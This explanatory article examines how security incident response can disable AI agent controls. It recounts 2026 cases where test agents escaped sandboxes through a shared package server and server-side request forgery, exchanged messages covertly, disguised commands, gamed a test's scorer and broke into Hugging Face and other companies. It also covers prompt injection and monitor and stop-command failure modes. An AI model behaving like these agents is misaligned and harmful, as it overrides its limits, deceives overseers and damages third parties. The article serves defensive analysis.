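# Conflicts between cybersecurity incident response and the containment of AI agents

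## How incident response and agent containment work

Incident response is the work a security team does after a breach of its organisation's computer systems. The team establishes what happened, stops the damage from spreading, removes the cause and restores service. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database, to take many steps towards a goal without approval for each. Agent containment consists of standing controls that limit what an agent can reach and do, along with the means of stopping it. Businesses are adopting agents quickly, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), and agents can also help with security work.

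Incident response and agent containment often depend on the same network connections, accounts, passwords and logs. A team that disconnects a server to shut out an intruder may therefore also cut the connection operators would use to stop an agent on that server. Keeping that connection open to control the agent may leave it open for the intruder too.

### The incident response cycle

The usual description of incident response has four phases and comes from Revision 2 of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in August 2012.

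To prepare for incidents, the organisation trains a team and equips it with contact lists, forensic workstations, network diagrams, a baseline of normal activity and clean system images for rebuilding machines. NIST advises having several separate means of communication in case one fails, and planning for out-of-band channels, such as paper or talking in person, which do not pass through the affected systems. Many organisations also write playbooks, which list the steps for handling a given kind of incident.

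Detection and analysis start with a sign that something is wrong, but an organisation's sensors may raise thousands or even millions of alerts a day, some of them false. When the team believes that an incident is real, it works out which systems are affected, who or what started the incident and how it is proceeding. It then ranks the incident by the harm to services and information and the effort needed to recover. Handlers record each step and its time from the first suspicion onwards, preferably working in pairs so that one can keep the log while the other deals with the incident.

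Containment stops the incident from spreading. The team may shut a system down, disconnect it from the network or disable some of its functions. This gives the team time to design a proper remedy. NIST lists criteria for choosing among these options, including the need to preserve evidence and keep services available. Handlers can alter a machine just by working on it, so NIST prefers that they preserve evidence by taking a snapshot of the system early.

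The guide also warns that disconnecting a machine can cause further damage. A malicious program may contact another machine at regular intervals, and when a handler cuts the network connection and the contact fails, the program may overwrite or encrypt everything on the disk. The guide predates AI agents, but this warning matters a good deal for them because disconnecting a machine changes what the software on it does next.

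Eradication means removing the cause of the incident and everything the intruder left behind. On every affected machine, handlers delete malware, disable breached accounts and close the vulnerabilities that the intruder used. In recovery, administrators restore systems from clean backups or rebuild them from scratch, change passwords, install patches and tighten firewall rules. They often log more than before, since attackers tend to return to a system that has been breached. Teams move back and forth between these phases, for example when they check for more infected machines while cleaning the ones they know about. The cycle ends with a review meeting, which NIST recommends holding within several days. There the team asks, among other things, whether any of the responders' actions hindered recovery.

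NIST replaced the guide in April 2025. Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), explains that the old cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two. Incidents now come often, and recovery can take weeks or months. The new model therefore uses the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which Nelson and colleagues treat as part of running an organisation rather than part of the response. Detect, Respond and Recover are the response itself. In this model, organisations apply lessons to all six functions as soon as they learn them, without waiting for a review at the end.

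Revision 3 also no longer gives detailed instructions for carrying out a response. Nelson and colleagues judged that these details change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one static publication. They point readers elsewhere for the practical steps and let each organisation use whichever life cycle suits it. Many people have kept the old one. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, takes Revision 3 as its reference, yet the workflow in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) still follows the four phases of 2012. The older names are also more useful here because they refer to actions, and particular actions conflict with agent containment.

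### The parts of an agent

A model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. Software turns it into an agent by running a loop. The software sends the model the task, the record so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request, such as a database query. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the task ends or something interrupts it. If an organisation rents its model from an outside provider, every turn of the loop crosses the organisation's network boundary.

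To use its tools on other systems, an agent needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access. Many agents also have a memory, which is stored text that the software feeds back to the model in later steps or tasks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance from security agencies in five countries, defines agentic systems by their reliance on an AI model to interpret and reason about a situation. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising that guidance, says each agent comes with a language model, input and output streams, tools, permissions, external data sources and a memory.

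These parts may be in different places. The model may run at a provider and the software on a company server, while the memory is stored in a database and the permissions are held in an identity service that hundreds of other programs use. This complicates containment in the incident-response sense, because responders normally isolate a unit such as a device, an account or a stretch of network. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, argues that such units worked because the make-up of ordinary systems was fairly stable. With an agent, responders may draw the boundary too tightly and miss an affected part, or too widely and shut down a whole business process.

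### The controls around an agent

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to isolate what runs in it from other systems. OpenAI describes a typical one in its technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which its own test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Each run had a separate container that held tools such as a shell, Python and a browser.

Egress rules govern traffic leaving the sandbox or the network. In OpenAI's case, the containers were supposed to fetch software from an internal package server running Artifactory, not from public sites. Some workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. These rules always involve a compromise, because an agent that can reach nothing can do very little, but each permitted service is something the agent can act on.

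A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions or written reasoning and raises alerts. OpenAI's monitors look for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass safeguards, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. An approval step comes before an action takes effect. In the "auto-review" mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model examines any tool call that requires elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user.

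Limited permissions follow an old security principle, least privilege, which gives each user only the rights the job requires. The principle also applies to agents, both before and during an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI lists containment measures specifically for agentic systems, which are disabling tools, strengthening authorisation and checking that the agent has least privilege.

A stop command is an instruction from operators that ends or pauses an agent's run. To stop an agent in a large organisation, someone has to know which processes belong to it and be able to reach all of them. After the July incident, OpenAI began building company-wide tools to halt test runs by type of workload, agent or task. Japan AISI recommends a separate control interface that has higher privileges than the AI system and keeps working when the system misbehaves.

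Researchers in AI control, a branch of AI safety research, design their proposals for models that may be untrustworthy. The five-country guidance gives organisations similar advice. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, the agencies ask them to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

Sandboxes and firewall rules keep working when nobody is watching, but monitors, approval steps and stop commands work only while messages get through and logins remain valid. Incident responders routinely interrupt messages and cancel logins, which can disable those controls.

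### What playbooks take for granted

A playbook rests on beliefs about who the intruder is and what will end the intrusion. Agents can break at least three of them.

Playbooks are generally written on the assumption that the intruder comes from outside. In all seven examples of incidents that Nelson and colleagues give in Revision 3, the culprit is "an attacker", who might send phishing emails or deploy ransomware. The legal definition they quote is wider and covers any violation of security or acceptable-use policies. The 2012 guide has a category for authorised users who break the rules, so security teams do know about insiders. But they think of insiders as people, and NIST advises involving human resources when an employee is suspected.

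An agent that starts probing neighbouring servers is already inside the network, with a login its operator issued. There may be no outsider directing it. That case is called misaligned behaviour, which means the agent is pursuing something its developers or operators did not intend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The same activity was OpenAI's own testing.

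Playbooks also assume that the programs running on the defender's own servers can be trusted. Responders look for abnormal activity and trust their internal tools to help find it. Japan AISI points out that looking for abnormal activity worked because engineers could decide at the design stage what would count as abnormal. An agent's normal behaviour is hard to define because it may call different services from one task to the next. Using AI to analyse the evidence adds another dependency, and the Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to treat such tools as possible targets of attack and to consider running them in isolation.

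Disabling accounts, changing passwords and tightening the firewall all remove an intruder's access, but responders can't assume that this ends the incident. NIST noted in 2012 that human intruders come back. Removing access is even less certain to end an incident involving an agent, because the software may still be running, with the same unfinished task and whatever other routes its tools allow. OpenAI's test agents were back on the internet within three days of the company revoking their credentials.

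Microsoft finds that most of the fundamentals of incident response still hold for AI, although AI upsets the usual routine of tracing a fault to a line of code and patching it, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt the next time. Japan AISI likewise adds to NIST's cycle without replacing it. Keeping the cycle's phases seems right, because it is still sensible to contain an incident before repairing the damage. The individual steps are less reliable, because they were written for systems whose parts stay in place.

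Official guidance on those steps is unfinished. Japan AISI observes that Revision 3 was not written with AI in mind, although Nelson and colleagues list AI among the other risks that should inform decisions during an incident. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), applies NIST's framework to AI systems. According to Japan AISI, the draft calls for analysing model logs and suspending the autonomy of compromised systems. In slides for a workshop on AI incidents, NIST asks whether the existing guidance is sufficient and proposes one line of work on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. This division helps a team only if it already knows which of the two it is facing.

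### A support agent and its connections

Suppose that an online retailer, invented here as an example, runs a customer-support agent. The agent reads incoming tickets, looks up orders, writes replies and issues refunds, and large refunds wait for a member of staff to approve them. The model belongs to an outside provider. The surrounding software runs in a sandbox on the retailer's own servers, where the firewall permits six connections:

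- the model provider, which receives the record so far at every step and returns the model's next output;
- the ticket database, which holds messages, orders and refunds awaiting approval;
- the monitor, a second AI model on a separate server, which reads a feed of the agent's actions and alerts staff;
- the stop command, a small control service that the agent's software checks before every step;
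- the identity service, which issues access tokens and controls entry to the secrets store, where the retailer keeps its passwords;
- a shared package server, from which the agent and many of the retailer's other systems fetch software.

The software uses four credentials. An access token, valid for one hour, gives it access to the stop service, the package server and the secrets store. A refresh token lets it obtain a new access token when the old one expires, so the agent can work overnight without anyone logging in. The ticket database requires a password, which the software fetches from the secrets store at start-up and keeps in memory. The fourth credential is an account for the monitor's feed, which the agent's software uses to write to the feed and the monitor uses to read it. Sharing an account is poor practice, but large companies do similar things. For example, many of OpenAI's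 research workloads used one shared credential for a package server.

The link to the model provider needs none of the four because the provider accepts any traffic arriving over a private line from the retailer's network.

| Control | Connections it needs | Credentials it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | None to hold; package server for updates | None to hold; access token for updates |
| Egress rules | None | None |
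| Monitor | Monitor | Account shared with the agent |
| Approval step | Ticket database | Database password |
| Limited permissions | Identity service | Access token and refresh token |
| Stop command | Stop command; identity service for renewals | Access token and refresh token |

Two of these dependencies are easy to miss. The access token lists what the agent may do, so if the retailer narrows the agent's permissions, the change takes effect only at the next renewal, up to an hour later. The software can also check for a stop command only while it has a valid token, so the retailer's ability to halt the agent depends on the agent's own login.

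## Deciding whether an alert is a break-in or a misbehaving agent

Suppose the retailer's security team gets an alert. The support agent's access token has been used to open entries in the secrets store that the agent has never needed, and to send requests to neighbouring servers. The token is valid and belongs to the agent, so the alert alone does not show who or what is using it.

The team has to settle on a cause early, because that decision determines which playbook it follows and whom it calls. If it decides a credential was stolen, it cancels the credential and then looks for the thief. If it decides an agent is misbehaving, it stops the run and then examines the model and its task. Security staff handle thefts at any hour, but a question about a model's behaviour may go to researchers who won't look at it until Monday.

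OpenAI sorted its cases in a similar way in 2026. In May and June, its agents left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, where they exchanged test answers and ways to escape a sandbox. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company treated the episode as a research matter and acknowledged it publicly only in September, after outside researchers had published the deleted pages. It handled the Hugging Face intrusion through ordinary incident response and announced it the day after discovering its own involvement. In both cases, agents were using other people's websites to do better on a test. But anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents hadn't needed to break in, and OpenAI saw the episode as more of the misalignment it was already describing in its research.

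### Three causes of the same alert

The retailer's alert could have any of three causes. One is that an outsider copied the token, perhaps from a carelessly stored log, and is using it from another machine. In that case, the agent would keep answering tickets as usual.

Someone may have hijacked the agent by planting instructions in a support ticket, an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow a command written into a customer's complaint. The attacker never logs in, and every suspicious request comes from the agent's own software.

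The agent may also be acting on its own. For example, if a ticket concerns an order that is missing from the database, the agent might search for it with whatever access it has. OpenAI's message board began in a similar way on 12 May 2026, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it.

If the team mislabels an alert, its response can leave the cause in place. If the team cancels the token when the cause is a planted ticket, the ticket stays in the database and the agent reads it again on its next run. If the team stops the agent when a thief holds the token, the thief can keep using it until it expires, and can keep access for longer with the refresh token. If the team mistakes a self-directed agent for a thief, it may change the password and then give the new one to the same agent with the same unfinished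 task.

| | Outsider with a stolen credential | Agent hijacked by planted instructions | Agent acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | | | |
| Source of the requests | Usually a machine outside the agent's sandbox | The agent's sandbox | The agent's sandbox |
| The agent's record of its steps | No trace of the requests | Requests follow a text that asked for them | Requests often follow an obstacle in the task |
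| Connection with the task | None | None, or a false pretext | A way round the obstacle |
| Other runs | Normal | Same behaviour if they read the same text | Similar behaviour if the model and task are alike |
| **Safe first steps** | | | |
| Pause the run, keeping its memory and files | Requests continue, which points to an outsider | Requests stop | Requests from this run stop |
| Copy the logs and the record to storage the agent cannot reach | Keeps the trail of logins | Keeps the planted text | Keeps the agent's reasoning |
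| Hold new runs of the same agent | Costs some delay | Keeps the text away from other copies | Keeps other copies from doing the same |
| Discuss the incident where the agent's accounts have no access | Hides the plan from the intruder | Keeps the plan out of the agent's input | Keeps the plan out of the agent's input |
| Ask the owners of outside systems in the logs what they saw | May help to trace the intruder | May turn up the source of the text | May turn up a victim |

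None of these steps removes an outsider, so they only give responders time to find the cause. The pause has to come before anyone cancels the token, because cancelling it would also cut off the stop command. Pausing causes little disruption here because tickets can wait. An agent that runs machinery would have to bring it to a state in which it can be left idle without causing harm before pausing.

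The evidence can also mislead, because an intruder who has got into the sandbox can send requests from there and make a theft look like the agent's own work. Agents can tamper with their records too. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reviewed the July incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that agents had disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

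The causes can also overlap. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The message redirected the first agent, as in a hijacking, but it came from another of OpenAI's agents and no outsider took part.

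The right label also depends on whose systems a team is defending. The agents got into Hugging Face with its users' credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet. The incident was therefore a break-in by an outsider with stolen credentials for Hugging Face, but an agent acting on its own for OpenAI.

### How the two companies classified the July 2026 incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in an assigned piece of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

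The board grew out of the 12 May note, during training runs before the test. Agents wrote to it with the shared login for the package server, so they did not have to break into anything. By 26 May, some had also found a way onto the internet through that server. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not explain how the team interpreted this. The company has since said it used to treat misalignment largely as a research question, which may be why the observation never reached the leaders who handled the security incident in July.

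Someone at OpenAI may have seen a second board in June. The researchers who reconstructed the wiki's history found visits from OpenAI's San Francisco network, starting on 21 June, that looked like a person browsing. The agents' edits stopped the next day.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning machines in the research network to see which services they offered. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

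The responders correctly identified the company's own agents, not an outsider, as the cause. Their advice treated the activity as test behavior that could be allowed to continue. But the previous evening, agents had gained administrator access to the package server and created two administrator accounts. Responders reported finding signs of this only eight days later, and the agents kept their access until then.

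The agents' heavy traffic had knocked out the package server late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights, and they opened a security incident. They treated the case as a compromised server, so they took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

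On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used the board by the end of 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents found the board and declined to take part. Because most agents were not involved, a reviewer who read ten runs at random could easily have missed the attack.

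On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials with write access to the platform and shared them on the board. Early the next morning agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, and that afternoon they ran their first commands on one of its servers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to having administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. They ran code on 41 production servers in total, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials for the company's internal network and messaging platform. They also entered a customer's workload at Modal, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service. On 13 July they stole the signing key of OpenAI's own package server.

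METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most already had the answers to their tasks but expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained them in the intended way, which OpenAI's version did not do. OpenAI's responders did not classify the activity at the time, because the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests and OpenAI detected nothing suspicious until 19 July.

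On 16 July, Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion, which it had already noticed and removed. It had worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible, seemingly built on tools for security research, but it did not know which model was involved. It supposed that an attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

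There were some hints of another explanation. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face later told Fortune (2026) that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the result. That would be odd for a vandal, but a careful thief might do it, so it would not have settled the matter. The wrong guess about motive probably did little harm to Hugging Face's own defence, because closing the way in, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials were sensible whoever was responsible. But Hugging Face had no means of stopping the agents where they ran.

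On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and possible victim to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests to identity services from accounts connected with the package server. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test that day, but they still saw no connection with Hugging Face's announcement.

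On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because an intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI had tried to warn a victim and learned that it was itself the source of the attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

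The companies could identify the incident only by comparing their records. They had been in touch on 17 July, but about the wrong question. Comparing records that day might have given the answer sooner, if Hugging Face had already noticed the server's name. The discovery was also partly luck, because other activity triggered the alert that led to it. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have continued to see itself as a worried customer.

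### Was it a failure of response?

Some security specialists think OpenAI had enough information to act much earlier. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes two of the advisory firm's experts. Jake Williams argues that the security team knew agents were exploiting the package server and still did not add the monitoring that would have caught the next attempt. Williams calls this "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit points to many missing controls that could have prevented the incident.

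In OpenAI's defence, ExploitGym is a hacking test, so agents are supposed to look for weaknesses and exploit them. OpenAI had also made the models less likely to refuse because it wanted to know the most they could do, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out. An engineer who stopped every run that resembled an attack would have to stop the whole test.

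I think this is a good defence of how staff interpreted the alert on 27 June, but a poor defence of what they did after following it up.

The package server was not any agent's assigned target, and OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. Once responders learned that agents were communicating through the server and using it to move around the network, they knew the test was not running as designed. Even someone interested only in the scores had a reason to stop the test, because scores are unreliable when agents share answers.

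Williams's criticism is strongest about 5 July, when responders had found a server under the agents' control and OpenAI restarted the tests two days later. It is less fair where it treats the security team as a single body that knew everything. One team saw the board in May and the on-call staff saw it in June, but they did not pass on what they had seen, and the leaders in July did not know about it.

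OpenAI conceded in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although the technical report has "could" instead of "should". In an interview for *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both models improving faster than the company expected and things it could have done better internally.

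Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The attack came from runs that OpenAI launched after 6 July, and the main model in those runs had trained while the first message board was available. Stopping one test would not have undone that training, but it would have helped if it had led someone to find out what the board was for before testing resumed.

### Crossing a boundary as the trigger

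Every run of a hacking test looks hostile, so looking hostile is a poor reason to open an incident. A better reason is that an agent has gone outside its assignment. Before each run, operators would list the agent's target, the services and credentials it may use, and the other agents it may contact. They would open an incident for any activity outside that list, even if it looked harmless.

Under such a rule, the note of 12 May would have counted because it was a message between agents that were meant to be isolated, even though it was a polite request for a file, written with a login that OpenAI had issued. The internet access in late May and the movement through the network that responders found on 27 June would also have counted. The wiki posts would have counted if the agents' assignment was only to read the web.

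The same note shows how easily operators could draw the boundary in the wrong place. The package server's permissions let the agent write a file, so a monitor that reacted only to refused requests would not have raised an alert. The list has to describe what operators intend to allow, which may be narrower than what their systems permit.

It also has to be specific to each run. At OpenAI, only some runs had access to the web cache, so the same request might be routine in one run and forbidden in another. Agents often run into limits, usually for ordinary reasons such as a broken link, and if every refusal opened an incident, staff would stop paying attention. Ignoring refusals would also be risky, since on 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that then got out through the package server. Operators could log single refusals and open an incident for repeated attempts or any attempt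 that succeeds.

IANS recommends thresholds that mix the two approaches. Some, such as unauthorised access and attempts to bypass controls, are crossings. Another is scanning, which ExploitGym agents may do as part of their task. The firm advises staff to isolate any agent that passes a threshold and investigate before restoring its access. For a hacking test, the scanning threshold would need to apply only to machines outside the assignment.

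Watching for boundary crossings is less useful when an agent can do harm without crossing one. A hijacked support agent could issue hundreds of refunds, each just small enough to need no approval, without leaving its sandbox or using anyone else's login. The retailer would also have to watch for unusual refund amounts and patterns. In a test environment, though, a boundary crossing is clearly the better trigger, and staff can respond to it before they know whether an outsider, planted text or the agent itself caused it.

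### OpenAI's severity triggers

OpenAI has moved towards this approach. In August it was developing a framework of severity-based triggers, which will define which behaviours staff must escalate and how to respond at each level of severity. Its three examples are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting round another organisation's security controls. All three are crossings and occurred before or during the July incident.

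On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI's monitors now notify security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If an alert is severe enough to page the teams and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive, the company now expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule's effect depends heavily on what staff accept as a false positive. The June alert was accurate, and responders correctly attributed the scanning to test agents. If that explanation is enough to dismiss an alert, the new rule would have let the same run continue. To prevent that, staff would have to ask whether the agent had crossed a boundary, even when they already know why it was active.

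If both half-hour targets are met, an agent will be paused about an hour after the first visible sign. That would probably have been fast enough in July, when about eleven and a half hours passed between the agents' first theft of credentials from Hugging Face's production systems and their first command on one of its servers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

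Employees at OpenAI now have a separate way to report less urgent observations, like the one in late May. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. The first six cases it released include the agents' use of the package server as a message board. Any employee can flag a case for review by the safety and alignment teams, as Fried and Sabin report, and an employee whose call for disclosure is overruled can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer. These deadlines apply to publication, so an employee who sees agents leaving each other notes still needs someone to stop the run.

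## Network isolation

When an alert needs action, a security team often starts by isolating the affected machine, which means blocking some or all of its connections to other systems. Isolation is quick, easy to reverse, and useful even when nobody knows who the intruder is. But if an AI agent runs on the machine, the team must also decide whether to block the connections used to monitor and stop the agent.

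### Ways to isolate a machine

The mildest form of network isolation is blocking egress, where responders change the firewall rules so that traffic from the machine cannot leave the organisation's network. This keeps stolen data inside the network and cuts off an intruder who controls the machine from outside, but the machine can still reach other machines on the network.

Responders can also move the machine to a quarantine network, a separate network that their forensic tools can reach but business systems cannot. Some organisations instead redirect an attacker into a sandbox and watch what the attacker does. NIST advises them to consult their lawyers first. It warns against letting a known compromise continue in any other way, because the organisation may be liable if the attacker then attacks someone else.

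A stricter approach, used by Microsoft's security product Defender for Endpoint, cuts every connection except a short list. Microsoft's *Explain device actions* says that an isolated device keeps its link to the Defender service, which continues to monitor it. Customers can add exceptions for particular devices, processes, addresses or services, such as remote repair tools, but Microsoft also offers a mode that allows no exceptions. The product can isolate some workstations automatically. Microsoft reports 99% precision for automatic isolation, which means that about one in a hundred of these actions isolates a healthy machine.

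Defender's own monitoring keeps working during network isolation because Microsoft put it on the list of exceptions. A monitor that a company has built for its AI agents stops working unless someone has added it to that list.

### The support agent under isolation

If the retailer's team blocks the support agent's host from reaching the internet, the agent can keep working, because it never used the internet directly. Five of its six connections go to the retailer's own servers, and the sixth reaches the model provider over a private line.

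Full isolation cuts all six connections. This agent needs an output from the model before it can take another step, so full isolation roughly pauses it. But any program the agent has already started keeps running on the host, and staff can't see what the program is doing because the monitor receives nothing. The agent's software also still has the task and may keep trying to reach the model. If responders reconnect the host to examine it, the agent may resume before a stop command gets through.

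If the team makes exceptions for the monitor and the stop command, those two connections survive and the other four fail.

| Control | Full isolation | Only monitor and stop command connected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Holds | Holds |
| Egress rules | Hold | Hold |
| Monitor | Receives nothing | Works |
| Approval step | Large refunds wait | Large refunds wait |
| Limited permissions | Changes do not reach the agent | Changes do not reach the agent |
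| Stop command | Fails | Works until the access token expires |

The stop command then works for an hour at most, because the agent's software cannot renew its token without the identity service. The team could keep the identity service connected too, but it also controls access to the secrets store, whose unexplained use set off the alert. It would be safer to leave the service cut off and send the stop command immediately.

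Moving an agent's machine to a quarantine network could leave the agent running without supervision. This would happen if the quarantine network still had a route to the model provider's private line but the monitor and stop service stayed on the business network. If the team moves several agents' machines into the same quarantine network, the agents may also be able to reach each other.

### When a control loses its connection

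Under full isolation, the agent's software gets no answer when it checks for a stop command, and its programming determines what it does next. If it is designed to fail open, the agent keeps running and staff cannot stop it through the service that sends stop commands. If it is designed to fail closed, the agent halts, so staff can also stop it by cutting the connection.

The approval step fails closed, since a large refund waits until a person approves it. The monitor fails open because it only reads a feed and raises alerts, so the agent can keep working without it. The retailer could make it fail closed by having the software wait for a receipt from the monitor before each step. Limits on permissions fail open for up to an hour, while the current token keeps its old permissions, and then fail closed when the token stops working.

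Failing closed would mean that every fault in the monitor halts customer support, even on busy days when there is no incident. If the agent halts after issuing a refund but before recording it, the customer may be paid twice. After many such halts, staff will want to switch the check off. The retailer could compromise by halting only actions that change something, such as refunds, while letting the agent look up orders. For the stop command itself, there is little reason to fail open when the work can wait, as tickets can, but there may be more reason when the agent runs machinery.

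A control can also end the whole task when it blocks an action. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task prevents the agent from trying another way around the block.

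### Shared services as a way out

OpenAI's test agents were already isolated before the July incident. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described a test environment that allowed network access only for installing software through the internal package server. That exception gave the agents a way out of the environment and a way to communicate.

The agents' containers had no internet access, but they could reach an approved internal server that did. The server kept copies of public software packages and fetched others from the internet as needed. Agents found ways to make it send requests to addresses unrelated to packages, a technique called server-side request forgery. The only traffic that crossed the containers' own network boundary went to the approved server.

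OpenAI describes an early attempt on 8 May by an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the Google Drive files it referred to. That attempt failed, but other agents had succeeded by 26 May. The agent that OpenAI's network controls blocked on 9 July had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The firewall refused the direct connection as intended, but that made no difference while the package server was open.

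The server could carry messages because, as METR understands it, its makers did not design it to keep users' activity separate. Agents could see in its cache which files other agents had fetched. When OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, it removed the shared login that agents had used to leave notes in files. Agents then created folders and wrote their messages in the folder names, which required no more permission than installing a package did.

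The web cache, which OpenAI had set up so that agents could reach web content under central controls, had a similar weakness. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload used the cache and login tokens they had found exposed online to publish a small relay program on Hugging Face. The relay gave them a connection outside the central controls, and five minutes later they ran a Google search through it.

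Hugging Face faced the same difficulty as a defender. The agents controlled the servers they had taken over there by putting commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform, and a script on each server checked the dataset every five seconds. A firewall rule that blocked unfamiliar addresses would probably have allowed this traffic, because the servers were contacting their own company's site.

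This is a good reason for the retailer to leave the package server off the list of exceptions. Responders can get patches and forensic tools onto the isolated host without it. The retailer's other agents can still use the server after the first one has gone, and they may find whatever it left there. Blocking every agent's access to the server is safer, but it will delay any work that needs new software.

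### Sandboxes that were never closed

OpenAI's agents got out through weaknesses that nobody had known about. Anthropic's got out through connections that someone had left open.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The agent's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside partner that built the tests, knew this until a review in July.

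Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5's behavior in one test, in which it made extensive efforts to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public source of most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. In four runs of another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had identified. In one run, the agent also deleted a user's account.

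An internal research model that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real. The earliest incident, in January, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. Its search of 141,006 test runs found three of the four cases but missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the fourth case in August while collecting records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

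Telling the agents that they were offline probably made things worse, because some of them mistook real websites for parts of a simulation. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

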